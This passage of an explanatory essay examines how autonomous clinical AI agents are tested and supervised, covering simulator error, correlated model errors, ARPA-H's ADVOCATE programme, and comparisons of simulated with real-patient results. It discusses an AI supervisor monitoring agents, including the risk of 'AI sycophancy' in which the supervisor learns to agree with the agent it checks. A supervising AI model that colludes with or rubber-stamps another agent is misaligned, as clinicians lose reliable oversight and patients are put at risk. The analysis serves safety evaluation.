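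The original lemma bounds the total reward an agent collects over time, and the error can grow with the square of the horizon. Whether a patient came to harm during a stay is a yes-or-no question, so the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) fits better. That version bounds the difference in an agent's expected score by the total variation between whole trajectories. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to agents whose actions depend on the full history, such as a clinical agent with memory.

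All these figures describe the worst case, which Lobel and Parr illustrate with a pair of two-state models. In one, nobody ever leaves the good state, while in the other everyone has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. The medical equivalent is a simulator that omits a complication that kills 1% of surviving patients every half hour. After 72 hours, 76% of the real patients would be dead and every simulated one would be well. Comparing the simulator with hospital death rates would reveal an omission that large, unless the complication arose only from actions that the agent takes and doctors don't.

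The lemma therefore shows that even very good accuracy over half an hour cannot by itself guarantee accuracy over three days. It does not show that a three-day simulation is wrong. To keep the simple bound within one percentage point for 144 windows, ε would have to be below about 0.007%. Confirming that would take tens of thousands of real half-hours for each kind of patient and treatment. Showing that simulated potassium is usually within 10% of the true value does not measure ε. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that total variation is hard to estimate directly and that the error in a single step is often the real cause when long simulations go wrong.

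### When related models write the patient and grade the care

The number of harms counted also depends on how harm is judged. In many tests, one language model acts as the doctor, a second writes the patient's results, and a third grades the care. Suppose all three underestimate how much potassium a high diuretic dose removes. The first gives the dose, the second returns a normal potassium level, and the third records no harm because it rates the dose as sensible and the result is normal. More runs would make the measured harm rate more precise but would not correct this error.

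Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%.

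Using models from different companies helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families in a test that read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. With the error rates above, switching families would reduce shared acceptance from 2.9% to 2.2%, more than four times the rate expected if errors were independent. In their own data, shared acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the models it rose slightly.

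Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on a question in one set of exam questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. A different kind of grader may not solve it either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with another type of automated grader and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places.

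High agreement between graders does not correct for a faulty simulated patient, because they all see the same one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls this "agreement on distortion". Caban separately proposes multiplying the shares of valid signal that remain after each stage of a test. If the tasks lose 30% of the signal, the simulation 20% and the grading 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban acknowledges that the multiplication is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured those percentages for a clinical simulator.

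Checks on the simulator can miss bias too. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes and praise its work. Four published methods for evaluating simulators missed this bias, but the team's new method, which includes comparisons with real users, detected it.

A simulator's design can limit shared error. The Clinical Environment Simulator of Luo and colleagues does this with fixed rules and an answer key. A shared misconception can still enter through the generated test results, or through any treatment the key does not cover. Measurements from real patients are the surest way to expose it.

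### Staff who adapt to the agent

Many clinical agents advise people, so their safety depends on what those people do with the advice. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) includes reactions that raise this objection to the simulated tests of MIRA and AMIE. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, said simulation is at "some remove from the messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that MIRA's evaluation involved no interaction with practising doctors.

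Over several days, staff have time to form habits. On the first night, a nurse may check the weight trend the agent reports against the scales. After 20 correct summaries she may stop checking, and the agent then harms more patients even though it makes the same number of mistakes. Too many false alarms could instead lead her to ignore a true one.

Training may not prevent over-reliance on AI. *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, a blog post by janbeger, describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with AI training received advice containing planted errors. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3%, although they were free to ignore the advice. The trial used separate diagnostic cases, so it does not show whether reliance grows during a stay.

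Changes in staff behaviour also alter the data the agent receives. Doctors order tests partly because they suspect something is wrong. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests in two hospitals. For 86% of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. An agent can learn that a missing potassium test usually means nobody was worried. If doctors begin leaving such orders to the agent, a missing test no longer means that, but in a simulator built from older records it still would.

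Developers could put real nurses and doctors on a simulated ward for 72 hours. That would capture some adaptation, but it would lose the speed and low cost that make simulation attractive, and people may behave differently when they know that no patient can be hurt.

### Failures nobody listed

The invented admission includes a false weight because the example needed a mistake. A team building a simulated ward would have to think of that mistake and decide how often it occurs and who might notice it. Zhu and colleagues list other conditions that real settings impose, including partial data that arrive as a stream, delays, and differences between sites and scanners. Developers can add all of these to a simulation, but they choose what to add from what they already know.

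*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from smart homes, where agents control lights and other devices. An advanced simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera pointed at the real lights caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second, which checks of the final state had missed. A hospital equivalent would be a brief fall in blood pressure between two readings. A simulator that updates vital signs every five minutes cannot reproduce a one-minute fall, however many hospital stays it simulates.

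Even for a failure on the list, testers need to know how often it occurs in real care. Suppose the agent overdoses the patient in 20% of simulated stays where the admission weight is wrong. If 1 in 200 real stays has a wrong weight, the error causes overdoses in 0.1% of all stays. If 1 in 20 does, it causes them in 1%. The simulator can estimate the 20%, but only hospital data can show how often recorded weights are wrong.

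Language-model simulators also introduce unintended failures. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, GPT-5.2 simulated a task about moving hospital patients between rooms and added room details that were not in the specification, and the agent failed even though its plan was correct. A simulated harm rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

### How far the replies go

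Defenders of simulation can answer that bodies and treatments often correct deviations. Kidneys excrete surplus fluid, and a doctor who sees low blood pressure treats it. Suppose each patient has a 1% chance in each window of leaving the course the simulator predicts, and a 20% chance of returning to it once off course. The share of patients off course then levels off at just under 5% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20)), however long the stay lasts.

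Mu and colleagues provide some support for this. They had models predict whole hospital stays and compared the results with predictions made one step at a time from the true record. GPT-5.2 kept 86% of its single-step score over a full stay, and their own model kept 93%. But the test conditions favoured the models, which followed the treatments that doctors had actually given and received the diagnoses from the discharge summary. The team also excluded the longest stays. The results show that drift can be modest under recorded care, but not what happens when an agent chooses the treatment.

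Correction also fails in the cases that matter most for safety. A patient whose heart stops during two hours of low potassium does not return to the predicted course. The agent's memory may also stay wrong after the patient's body recovers. For example, the kidneys can clear the extra fluid while "admission weight 80 kg" remains in the notes. The 5% describes patients at one moment, but a harm rate counts everyone hurt at any point in the stay.

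Another reply is to restart the simulator from real records. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some researchers keep simulated runs below about ten steps to limit compounding error. A 72-hour stay could become 18 separate four-hour tests, each starting from a real patient's condition and each with a bound of 8%. This addresses the mathematical problem, but every restart replaces the patient the agent has been treating with one whom human doctors have treated. It removes the consequences of the agent's earlier decisions and anything that would have caused errors in its notes. The method is good for testing decisions at many points in a stay, but it cannot measure safety over the whole stay.

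The most successful reply is that a simulator only has to be accurate for the question being asked. Testing whether an agent notices that a note contradicts the recorded weight requires a realistic record and almost no physiology. Testing whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one may require only a correct ranking. *OccuBench* found the same top three agents with its main simulator and with another that was more capable than GPT-5.2, and the two simulators agreed on 24 of 28 pairwise comparisons. Zhan and colleagues used physical trials to learn where their simulator tended to pass agents that should have failed. Their method, which depends on such real measurements, then predicted failures on a path it had never physically measured, and it could advise against relying on the simulator there.

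This reply does little to support a claim about the rate of harm per stay, because that rate depends on physiology, records, staff and the frequency of every failure at once. For that claim, the premise about unchecked states still holds wherever an agent treats patients differently from the doctors in the data. The premise about accumulating error holds in a weaker form. Long simulations may be accurate, but developers have to show this by comparing them with whole real stays.

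None of the three replies addresses the premise that staff adapt, which still holds for any agent that works through people. The premise about unlisted failures is also true, but the same problem affects small trials. A failure that occurs in 1 in 2,000 stays has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a trial of 300 stays, while a simulator can produce it on demand once someone has thought of it.

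## The case for staged release under continuous supervision

Supporters of staged release expect some dangerous failures to appear only after an agent enters ordinary care, because small trials and simulators can both miss rare failures. They would therefore limit what a new agent may do, monitor it continuously, and widen its authority only as evidence accumulates.

In the invented heart failure admission, the agent might start in silent mode and then suggest diuretic doses for a doctor to approve. If doctors rarely had to correct it, the hospital might let it change doses by up to 20% without asking. The false weight could still mislead the agent, but the 20% limit would give staff time to notice before the patient lost too much fluid. The hospital could also withdraw this permission, for example if the developer replaced the agent's model.

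### The ADVOCATE programme

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt to release an agent in this way. More than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*. The agency wants an agent that is available day and night, adjusts medicines and appointments by itself, and calls in the clinical team when necessary.

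The programme concentrates on heart failure partly for legal reasons. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, explained in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for a defined group of patients.

ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026. It has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Three companies are building competing patient-facing agents:

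- Atman Health is combining a voice interface with a rule-based system that makes the clinical decisions.
- Tempus AI is extending its patient app, Olivia, to monitor people continuously and analyse meaningful changes in more depth.
- UpDoc is building an agent whose every action must pass a set of rules written by clinicians. Its award is worth up to $9.2 million, and its partners include Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, as Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reported.

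Stanford University is building a separate AI system to supervise these agents. Duke University will test the agents and their supervisor in five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser Permanente has 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics in the programme. It plans to run the agents in silent mode and then in pragmatic randomised trials, which compare treatments in ordinary care. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the independent evaluator. Under ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, organisations applying to run the health-system studies could not also apply to build an agent, so no team will run trials of its own product.

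ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals from January, divides the work into three phases.

| Months | Main test | What an agent has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | From month 9, simulated patients and synthetic data | Performance no worse than cardiologists', with serious errors below 5% |
| 13–24 | From month 21, real or simulated patients with full health records | The same comparison, with serious errors below 3% |
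| 25–39 | Randomised studies against usual care | Effects on hospital admissions, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events |

ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two phases. It therefore uses simulation to decide which agents continue, but does not rely on it to establish the rate of harm in real patients.

The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by about September 2028. On the January timetable, the large randomised studies would begin only after that, so the FDA would initially have to judge an agent on earlier and smaller studies. Atman's plan includes a silent-mode study at one hospital and, at month 12, an application to test the device on patients, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026).

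ADVOCATE has no results yet. UpDoc was due to present its approach to clinical researchers at Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds October 23, 2026* (2026), but the first independent evaluation is not expected to start until mid-2027.

### An AI supervisor and its blind spots

If clinicians have to approve every dose change, an agent can treat only as many patients as the clinicians have time to check. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to take over much of this checking. It would read the patient's messages and the agent's proposals, estimate the risk of acting or failing to act, and decide which proposals need a clinician's review. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could stop it and switch it to a safe mode. Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agents themselves.

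Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and the third has a research agent audit individual claims and give reasons that people can inspect. In the invented admission, the first stage would catch a tenfold overdose, and the second could block a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot tolerate. The agent could search the record and find the nurse's note about the copied weight. But if it audits only the cases that earlier stages flag, it may never check this one, because 80 kg is an ordinary weight and the resulting dose may break no rule.

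A supervisor built on a language model may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, since even models from different companies often share errors. ARPA-H requires the two to be trained separately, partly to prevent "AI sycophancy", in which the supervisor learns to agree with the agent. But the programme excludes building new foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such systems are built, so the supervisor and the agent will both start from existing ones. They will also read the same health records, and separate training does not correct an error in those records, such as a wrong entry for a patient's weight.

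ARPA-H's targets don't specify how many errors the supervisor must stop. By the end of the second phase, the supervisor should be able to judge the agent's accuracy more than 95% of the time. If this means judging more than 95% of outputs correctly, a supervisor that approved everything could pass. For example, if 3% of outputs contained serious errors, it would be right 97% of the time without stopping any of those errors.

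A more useful measure is the share of serious errors that the supervisor stops. Suppose an agent makes one medication decision a week for six months, and each decision has an independent 3% chance of being seriously wrong.

| Serious errors the supervisor stops | Chance that at least one reaches the patient in 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 95% | 4% |

Testers can estimate this share by planting known errors in the agent's proposals. They can also ask clinicians to review a random sample of approved actions. Random review finds errors nobody thought to plant, and it can expose a bad supervisor quickly, but it takes much longer to show that a supervisor is good. If the supervisor lets through serious errors in 0.15% of actions, as in the last row, reviewing 1,000 approved actions would uncover only one or two of them.

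The Duke Clinical Research Institute plans to evaluate the supervisor as well as the agents. Manesh Patel, who leads the work, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof".

### Rules that check each action

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the language model from making the final decision. Atman's model interprets records and talks to patients by phone or chat. A separate program, which always gives the same output for the same input, makes the clinical decisions. It contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. The program checks for contraindications before proposing a drug and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

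UpDoc already has a narrower product of this kind, for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Shrestha (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026) inferred how it probably works from FDA records and patents. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the formula for adjusting the dose. The patient reports meals, symptoms and glucose readings by voice or text. The software turns these into structured data, and a fixed program calculates the next dose.

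This design prevents one kind of error from building up over time. The maximum dose and the program's formula are the same on day 90 as on day one, however confused the conversation has become. A rule in separate software is also more reliable than an instruction that a language model may fail to follow.

The remaining danger is that the program receives wrong or incomplete data. As Shrestha points out, a wrong unit or a missed symptom of low blood sugar can corrupt an otherwise correct calculation. In the invented admission, the program would respond properly to a weight gain that never happened. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent confirm important facts with the patient, or by blocking a dose change when two entries conflict.

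Rules that check each action alone can also allow a harmful series of actions. Three small increases in a diuretic dose might each fall within the permitted limit but together remove too much fluid in one night. To prevent this, the rules have to cover the whole sequence, for example by blocking a second increase until a new kidney test comes back. Clinicians cannot write a rule for every combination of illnesses and drugs, so the agent has to escalate cases that fall outside the rules. If it escalates too many, it saves little work.

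### Sentinel: judging each reading afresh

A developer can also give an agent one small task and have it start fresh each time. Sentinel, from the remote-monitoring company AnsibleHealth, works this way. Patients send blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from home, and Sentinel sorts the readings by urgency. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past readings.

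For each new reading, Sentinel uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a set of 21 tools to look through the patient's history, medicines, notes and recent calls. It then assigns one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or no issue. In the test, it used its tools about ten times per reading, took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading and kept no memory between readings.

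In one case, an 87-year-old woman weighed 72.05 kg the day after she left hospital. Most of the clinicians who reviewed the reading saw no issue. Sentinel found that she had previously weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg, had swollen legs and was taking a diuretic. It classified the reading as urgent, and two doctors who later reviewed the case agreed that it needed prompt action.

Because Sentinel starts afresh each time, a misjudgement on Monday does not remain in its notes on Tuesday. Errors in the health record can still affect it, since it rereads the record on every run. In live use, staff could also write a note based on a wrong alert, and Sentinel would then read its earlier mistake back from the record. An agent with no memory of its own alerts may also repeat them, a problem ICUGuardian addresses by storing patient states. Sentinel can partly avoid this by checking whether staff have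 already called the patient.

The test used 500 readings from 340 patients on a single day. Three clinicians from a group of six reviewed each reading, and their majority view became the reference answer for the 467 readings where they had a majority. Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 emergencies. It rated 22.5% of readings as more serious than the majority did (overtriage) and 8.1% as less serious.

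Kim and colleagues also compared Sentinel with individual clinicians. They scored each clinician against the other two who had reviewed the same reading, and excluded readings on which those two disagreed. By this measure, Sentinel recognised 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians recognised 60.0%.

The scoring method probably makes Sentinel's advantage over a typical clinician look larger than it is. The published counts imply that all three clinicians agreed on 8 of the 24 emergencies and split two to one on the other 16. In a split case, the method counts only the clinician who missed the emergency and leaves out the two who spotted it. If all 72 votes are counted, the clinicians recognised an emergency in 56 of them, or 78%, compared with Sentinel's 96%. The 78% figure favours the clinicians, because their own votes decided which cases were emergencies.

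The clinicians also worked from prepared summaries and typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading. AnsibleHealth built Sentinel, paid for the study and supplied the data, and all six clinicians are authors of the paper. The study did not measure whether Sentinel's decisions would have kept anyone out of hospital.

### When clinicians tire of alerts

Every form of supervision depends on somebody responding, as two earlier trials of home monitoring illustrate. In Tele-HF, a heart failure trial, the average patient generated 35 alerts requiring staff contact over six months, but staff had no set procedure for handling them. The monitoring did not significantly reduce deaths or readmissions. A later trial, TIM-HF2, gave doctors at a round-the-clock centre clear procedures and the power to change medicines. Kim and colleagues recount that deaths fell by 30%, but that the benefit disappeared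 within a year of the service ending.

Sentinel wrongly flagged 52 readings as needing action within a day, compared with 148 for a fixed-threshold system. But Sentinel missed 12 of the 104 readings that did need action, while the fixed-threshold system missed 2.

The workload could still be heavy. Sentinel classified 33.2% of the 500 readings as urgent or emergency. At that rate, a service receiving 1,000 readings a day would have about 330 to follow up, including 126 within the hour. In a separate test on 100 randomly chosen readings, the share was only 10.4%, so a service could not use this study to plan its staffing.

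Kim and colleagues argue that Sentinel's extra alerts are more useful than ordinary false alarms because they come with reasons, though even a warranted alert takes up a nurse's time. Two doctors reviewed the 17 most extreme cases and concluded that none was clearly overtriage, although they considered six debatable. They could see Sentinel's reasoning as they decided, which may have influenced them.

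A hospital can avoid widening the agent's authority faster than staff can handle its escalations. If response times lengthen or clinicians begin approving almost everything within seconds, the hospital can enrol fewer patients or reduce what the agent may do. That would slow ADVOCATE's expansion, and ARPA-H has said it prefers more automation.

Missed problems are harder to monitor than alerts. When an agent wrongly decides that a reading needs no action, nobody receives a message. The mistake may appear only when the patient reaches an emergency department, perhaps one outside the health system running the agent. Supervisors therefore need to track patients' outcomes as well as review the agent's actions.

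### What regulators require after release

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software, which combines an AI conversation with treatment decisions, as substantially equivalent to an older insulin-dose calculator. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical testing. Shrestha suggests this was probably acceptable because the dosing program was fixed, so the decision offers little support for an agent that chooses treatments itself.

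The FDA also approved UpDoc's plan for future changes, which describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will test them. UpDoc can make those changes without applying again, but it may not use the plan to change the core clinical decisions, and its insulin dosing must remain deterministic. The public records do not show which language model UpDoc uses or how it would validate a replacement. Replacing the model could affect long-term safety because a new one might extract different facts from the same conversation.

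After release, American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. These reports depend on someone suspecting the device, but a doctor may blame heart failure for a kidney injury that the agent caused. ARPA-H has a separate programme, PRECISE-AI, to develop ways to automatically detect and correct declines in the performance of clinical AI tools.

Rules for continuously supervising an autonomous agent are still under development. ARPA-H and the FDA intend to work them out through ADVOCATE. The patient-facing agents will need authorisation as medical devices, while the supervisor is intended for FDA qualification as a tool for evaluating other devices. If the FDA qualifies it, other developers could use it to monitor their own agents.

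The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life. They must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths within 10. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems, including, where relevant, their interactions with other AI systems, which could cover an agent and its supervisor. The Act's monitoring duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028.

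### The risk to early patients

In a staged release, some patients will encounter failures that earlier tests missed. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in a statement quoted by Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". Early patients may gain little from the trial itself, since finding a failure mostly benefits people treated later.

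Supporters reply that existing care also harms people. Patients with heart failure often need four types of medicine, which doctors introduce and increase gradually over months. Hodson reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were taking at least three of them at target doses. If an agent could safely bring more patients to those doses, delaying its release would also lead to deaths.

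This argument is strongest for patients who would otherwise receive little specialist care, which is why ADVOCATE pays particular attention to rural areas. But these patients may be the hardest to protect when the agent fails. An agent can escalate a dangerous potassium result at two in the morning, but somebody has to answer, and the nearest hospital may be hours away. People must also be available to respond if the supervisor switches an agent to safe mode while hundreds of patients are halfway through changes to their medicines.

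Health systems can reduce the risk by starting with patients who live near a staffed clinic, obtaining their informed consent and making sure a clinician can take over at any time. They can also decide in advance what rate of harm would stop them from expanding the release. Good results in these first patients would not show that the agent was safe for someone living alone, far from a hospital, so each expansion to a new group needs its own period of close supervision.

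## Whether simulated results have predicted behaviour with real patients

Supporters of staged release use simulation to decide which agents may start seeing patients, so they too need simulated results to hold outside the simulator. Testing the same system inside and outside the simulator is the direct way to check this. The clearest comparisons come from chatbots that advise the public and models that score hospital patients' risk, both of which are simpler than a clinical agent.

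### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. It tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a symptom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

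The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
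|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Human participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss happened during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, because they often lacked the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people described almost the same headache to GPT-4o. It told the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

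Participants also discarded correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at keeping the correct ones.

The 60-percentage-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because everybody gives exactly one answer. The gap there was at least 12 points, which is still large for a decision about whether to call an ambulance.

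### Replacing the participants with a language model

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, with instructions adapted from earlier research on simulated medical conversations. GPT-4o had to behave as someone with no medical knowledge, use plain and fairly short sentences, and invent no symptoms. It read the same scenario, consulted one of the same three models and answered the same two questions. The team ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 conversations in all.

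The simulated participants did better than the human ones, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of cases. This was almost exactly the rate of the models alone, so on this measure the simulation reproduced none of the difficulty that human participants had. It did reproduce more than half of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions.

The simulated participants also varied much less than human participants given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated participants chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

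The more serious failure was that the simulations poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy on each scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated participants was also 10 points easier for people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates little or no relationship. The exact values deserve little weight because each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, and simulated scores bunched at 0% and 100% tend to flatten it. Even so, a developer who had used these simulations to find the dangerous scenarios would often have picked the wrong ones.

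Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard medical test. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The study ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old, which limits what it can show about current clinical agents. Stronger models may ask better questions and so recover some of the missing facts. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but did not know whether their users would benefit. ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of written emergency scenarios, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*. That result does not show how people would have used the advice.

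The participants were also members of the public, paid £2.25 each to imagine an illness. A patient with real gallstones knows where it hurts without reading a scenario, but may be too frightened to explain it well. Each conversation was a single consultation, with no nurse to notice a mistake and no second visit to correct it. The findings therefore apply more to an agent that manages heart failure by talking to patients at home than to one that reads monitors in intensive care.

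### Simulated patients who pass for real

Bean and colleagues used a simple simulated patient, so a better one might predict more. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicate and express emotion. Their simulator controls each patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style separately, so an anxious patient and a terse one can have the same illness.

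Fifteen human graders then tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team also used five patient personas, with 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, to test how well four language models judged urgency. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result. An evaluation that uses only calm, articulate patients would miss this weakness. Matos and colleagues mostly work at Verily, which has its own health assistant, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though this finding does not favour such products.

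A grader can judge whether a simulated conversation could have come from a person, but that doesn't show whether the simulation predicts an agent's failures. To predict them, simulated patients as a group have to cause the agent's mistakes about as often as real patients do, and in the same situations. Suppose one heart failure patient in ten has stopped taking her diuretic and won't mention it unless asked. If the simulated patients always volunteer this fact, every transcript can look natural, but the test won't reveal that the agent forgets to ask. Measuring how well graders spot fakes is therefore no substitute for directly comparing an agent's error rate among real anxious patients with its error rate among simulated ones.

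*The Average Patient* (2026) shows that simulated patients can be plausible individually but too alike as a group. It compares 17 language models playing psychiatric patients with real people who filled in the same questionnaires. One of these, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression and scores each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Among real people with totals from 15 to 24, between 10% and 15% of answers were "not at all", compared with at most 4.5% of the models' answers. Simulated patients with the same total had nearly the same symptoms, although real people with the same total can have quite different ones. By the study's measure, responses from a single model varied 3.0 to 8.6 times less than real responses did.

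A formula in the study explains why writing more simulated patients does not necessarily add variety:

H(answers) ≤ I(description; answers) + Σ H(answer to each question | description)

H measures variety in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The first term on the right is the information the answers take from the patient's description, and the second is the randomness that remains in the answers when the description is fixed. A description that only names one of four severities carries at most two bits. If the model answers each question almost the same way every time it is given the same description, the second term is close to zero, and a thousand simulated patients amount to about four different ones.

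Adding enough randomness to match the variety of real patients made the combinations of symptoms unrealistic. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile and having it supply only the words worked better, and restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. The Clinical Environment Simulator starts from real emergency visits, so this problem should be smaller for its patients, at least in their initial condition.

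The lack of variety distorted a test of another AI system, an agent that interviews patients and assesses their depression. Because the simulated patients had nearly every symptom, the test could not show whether the agent recognised when a symptom was absent. Models told to act mildly depressed also gave answers that fit a more severe category, so the test unfairly marked down an agent that read those answers correctly but disagreed with the assigned label. The agent's severity rating matched the label for about a quarter of these patients, compared with about half of those built from real profiles.

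The same study offers some support for Bean and colleagues' use of healthy volunteers. In its data, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total score, while no language model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often. People who pretend to be ill may be closer to real patients than a language model is, although a questionnaire is easier to fake than a conversation.

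Developers of medical chatbots often acknowledge that simulated tests may not predict how their systems behave with real patients. Patwardhan (2026) tested a symptom checker on synthetic cases and simulated conversations, then called for a trial with actual users. AMIE has already chatted with real patients before urgent-care appointments, and ReachMD reports that the supervisors watching every conversation never had to stop one. That is encouraging for a short, supervised interview, but it cannot show how AMIE would manage treatment over several days.

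### From past records to live wards

Risk models for hospital monitoring avoid the problem of conversation because they use data that staff record anyway. Developers usually test these models on data from past patients, which raises a similar question of whether the results will hold on a live ward.

The best-known case of a model performing worse than its developer reported involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, the health-record company, sold hospitals a sepsis model with a reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's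 hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then identified one reason why tests on past records can overstate such a model's accuracy. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record. When the researchers counted only the scores the original model produced before doctors had begun to act, its accuracy fell to about the level of chance. The model had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions, which does not help a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

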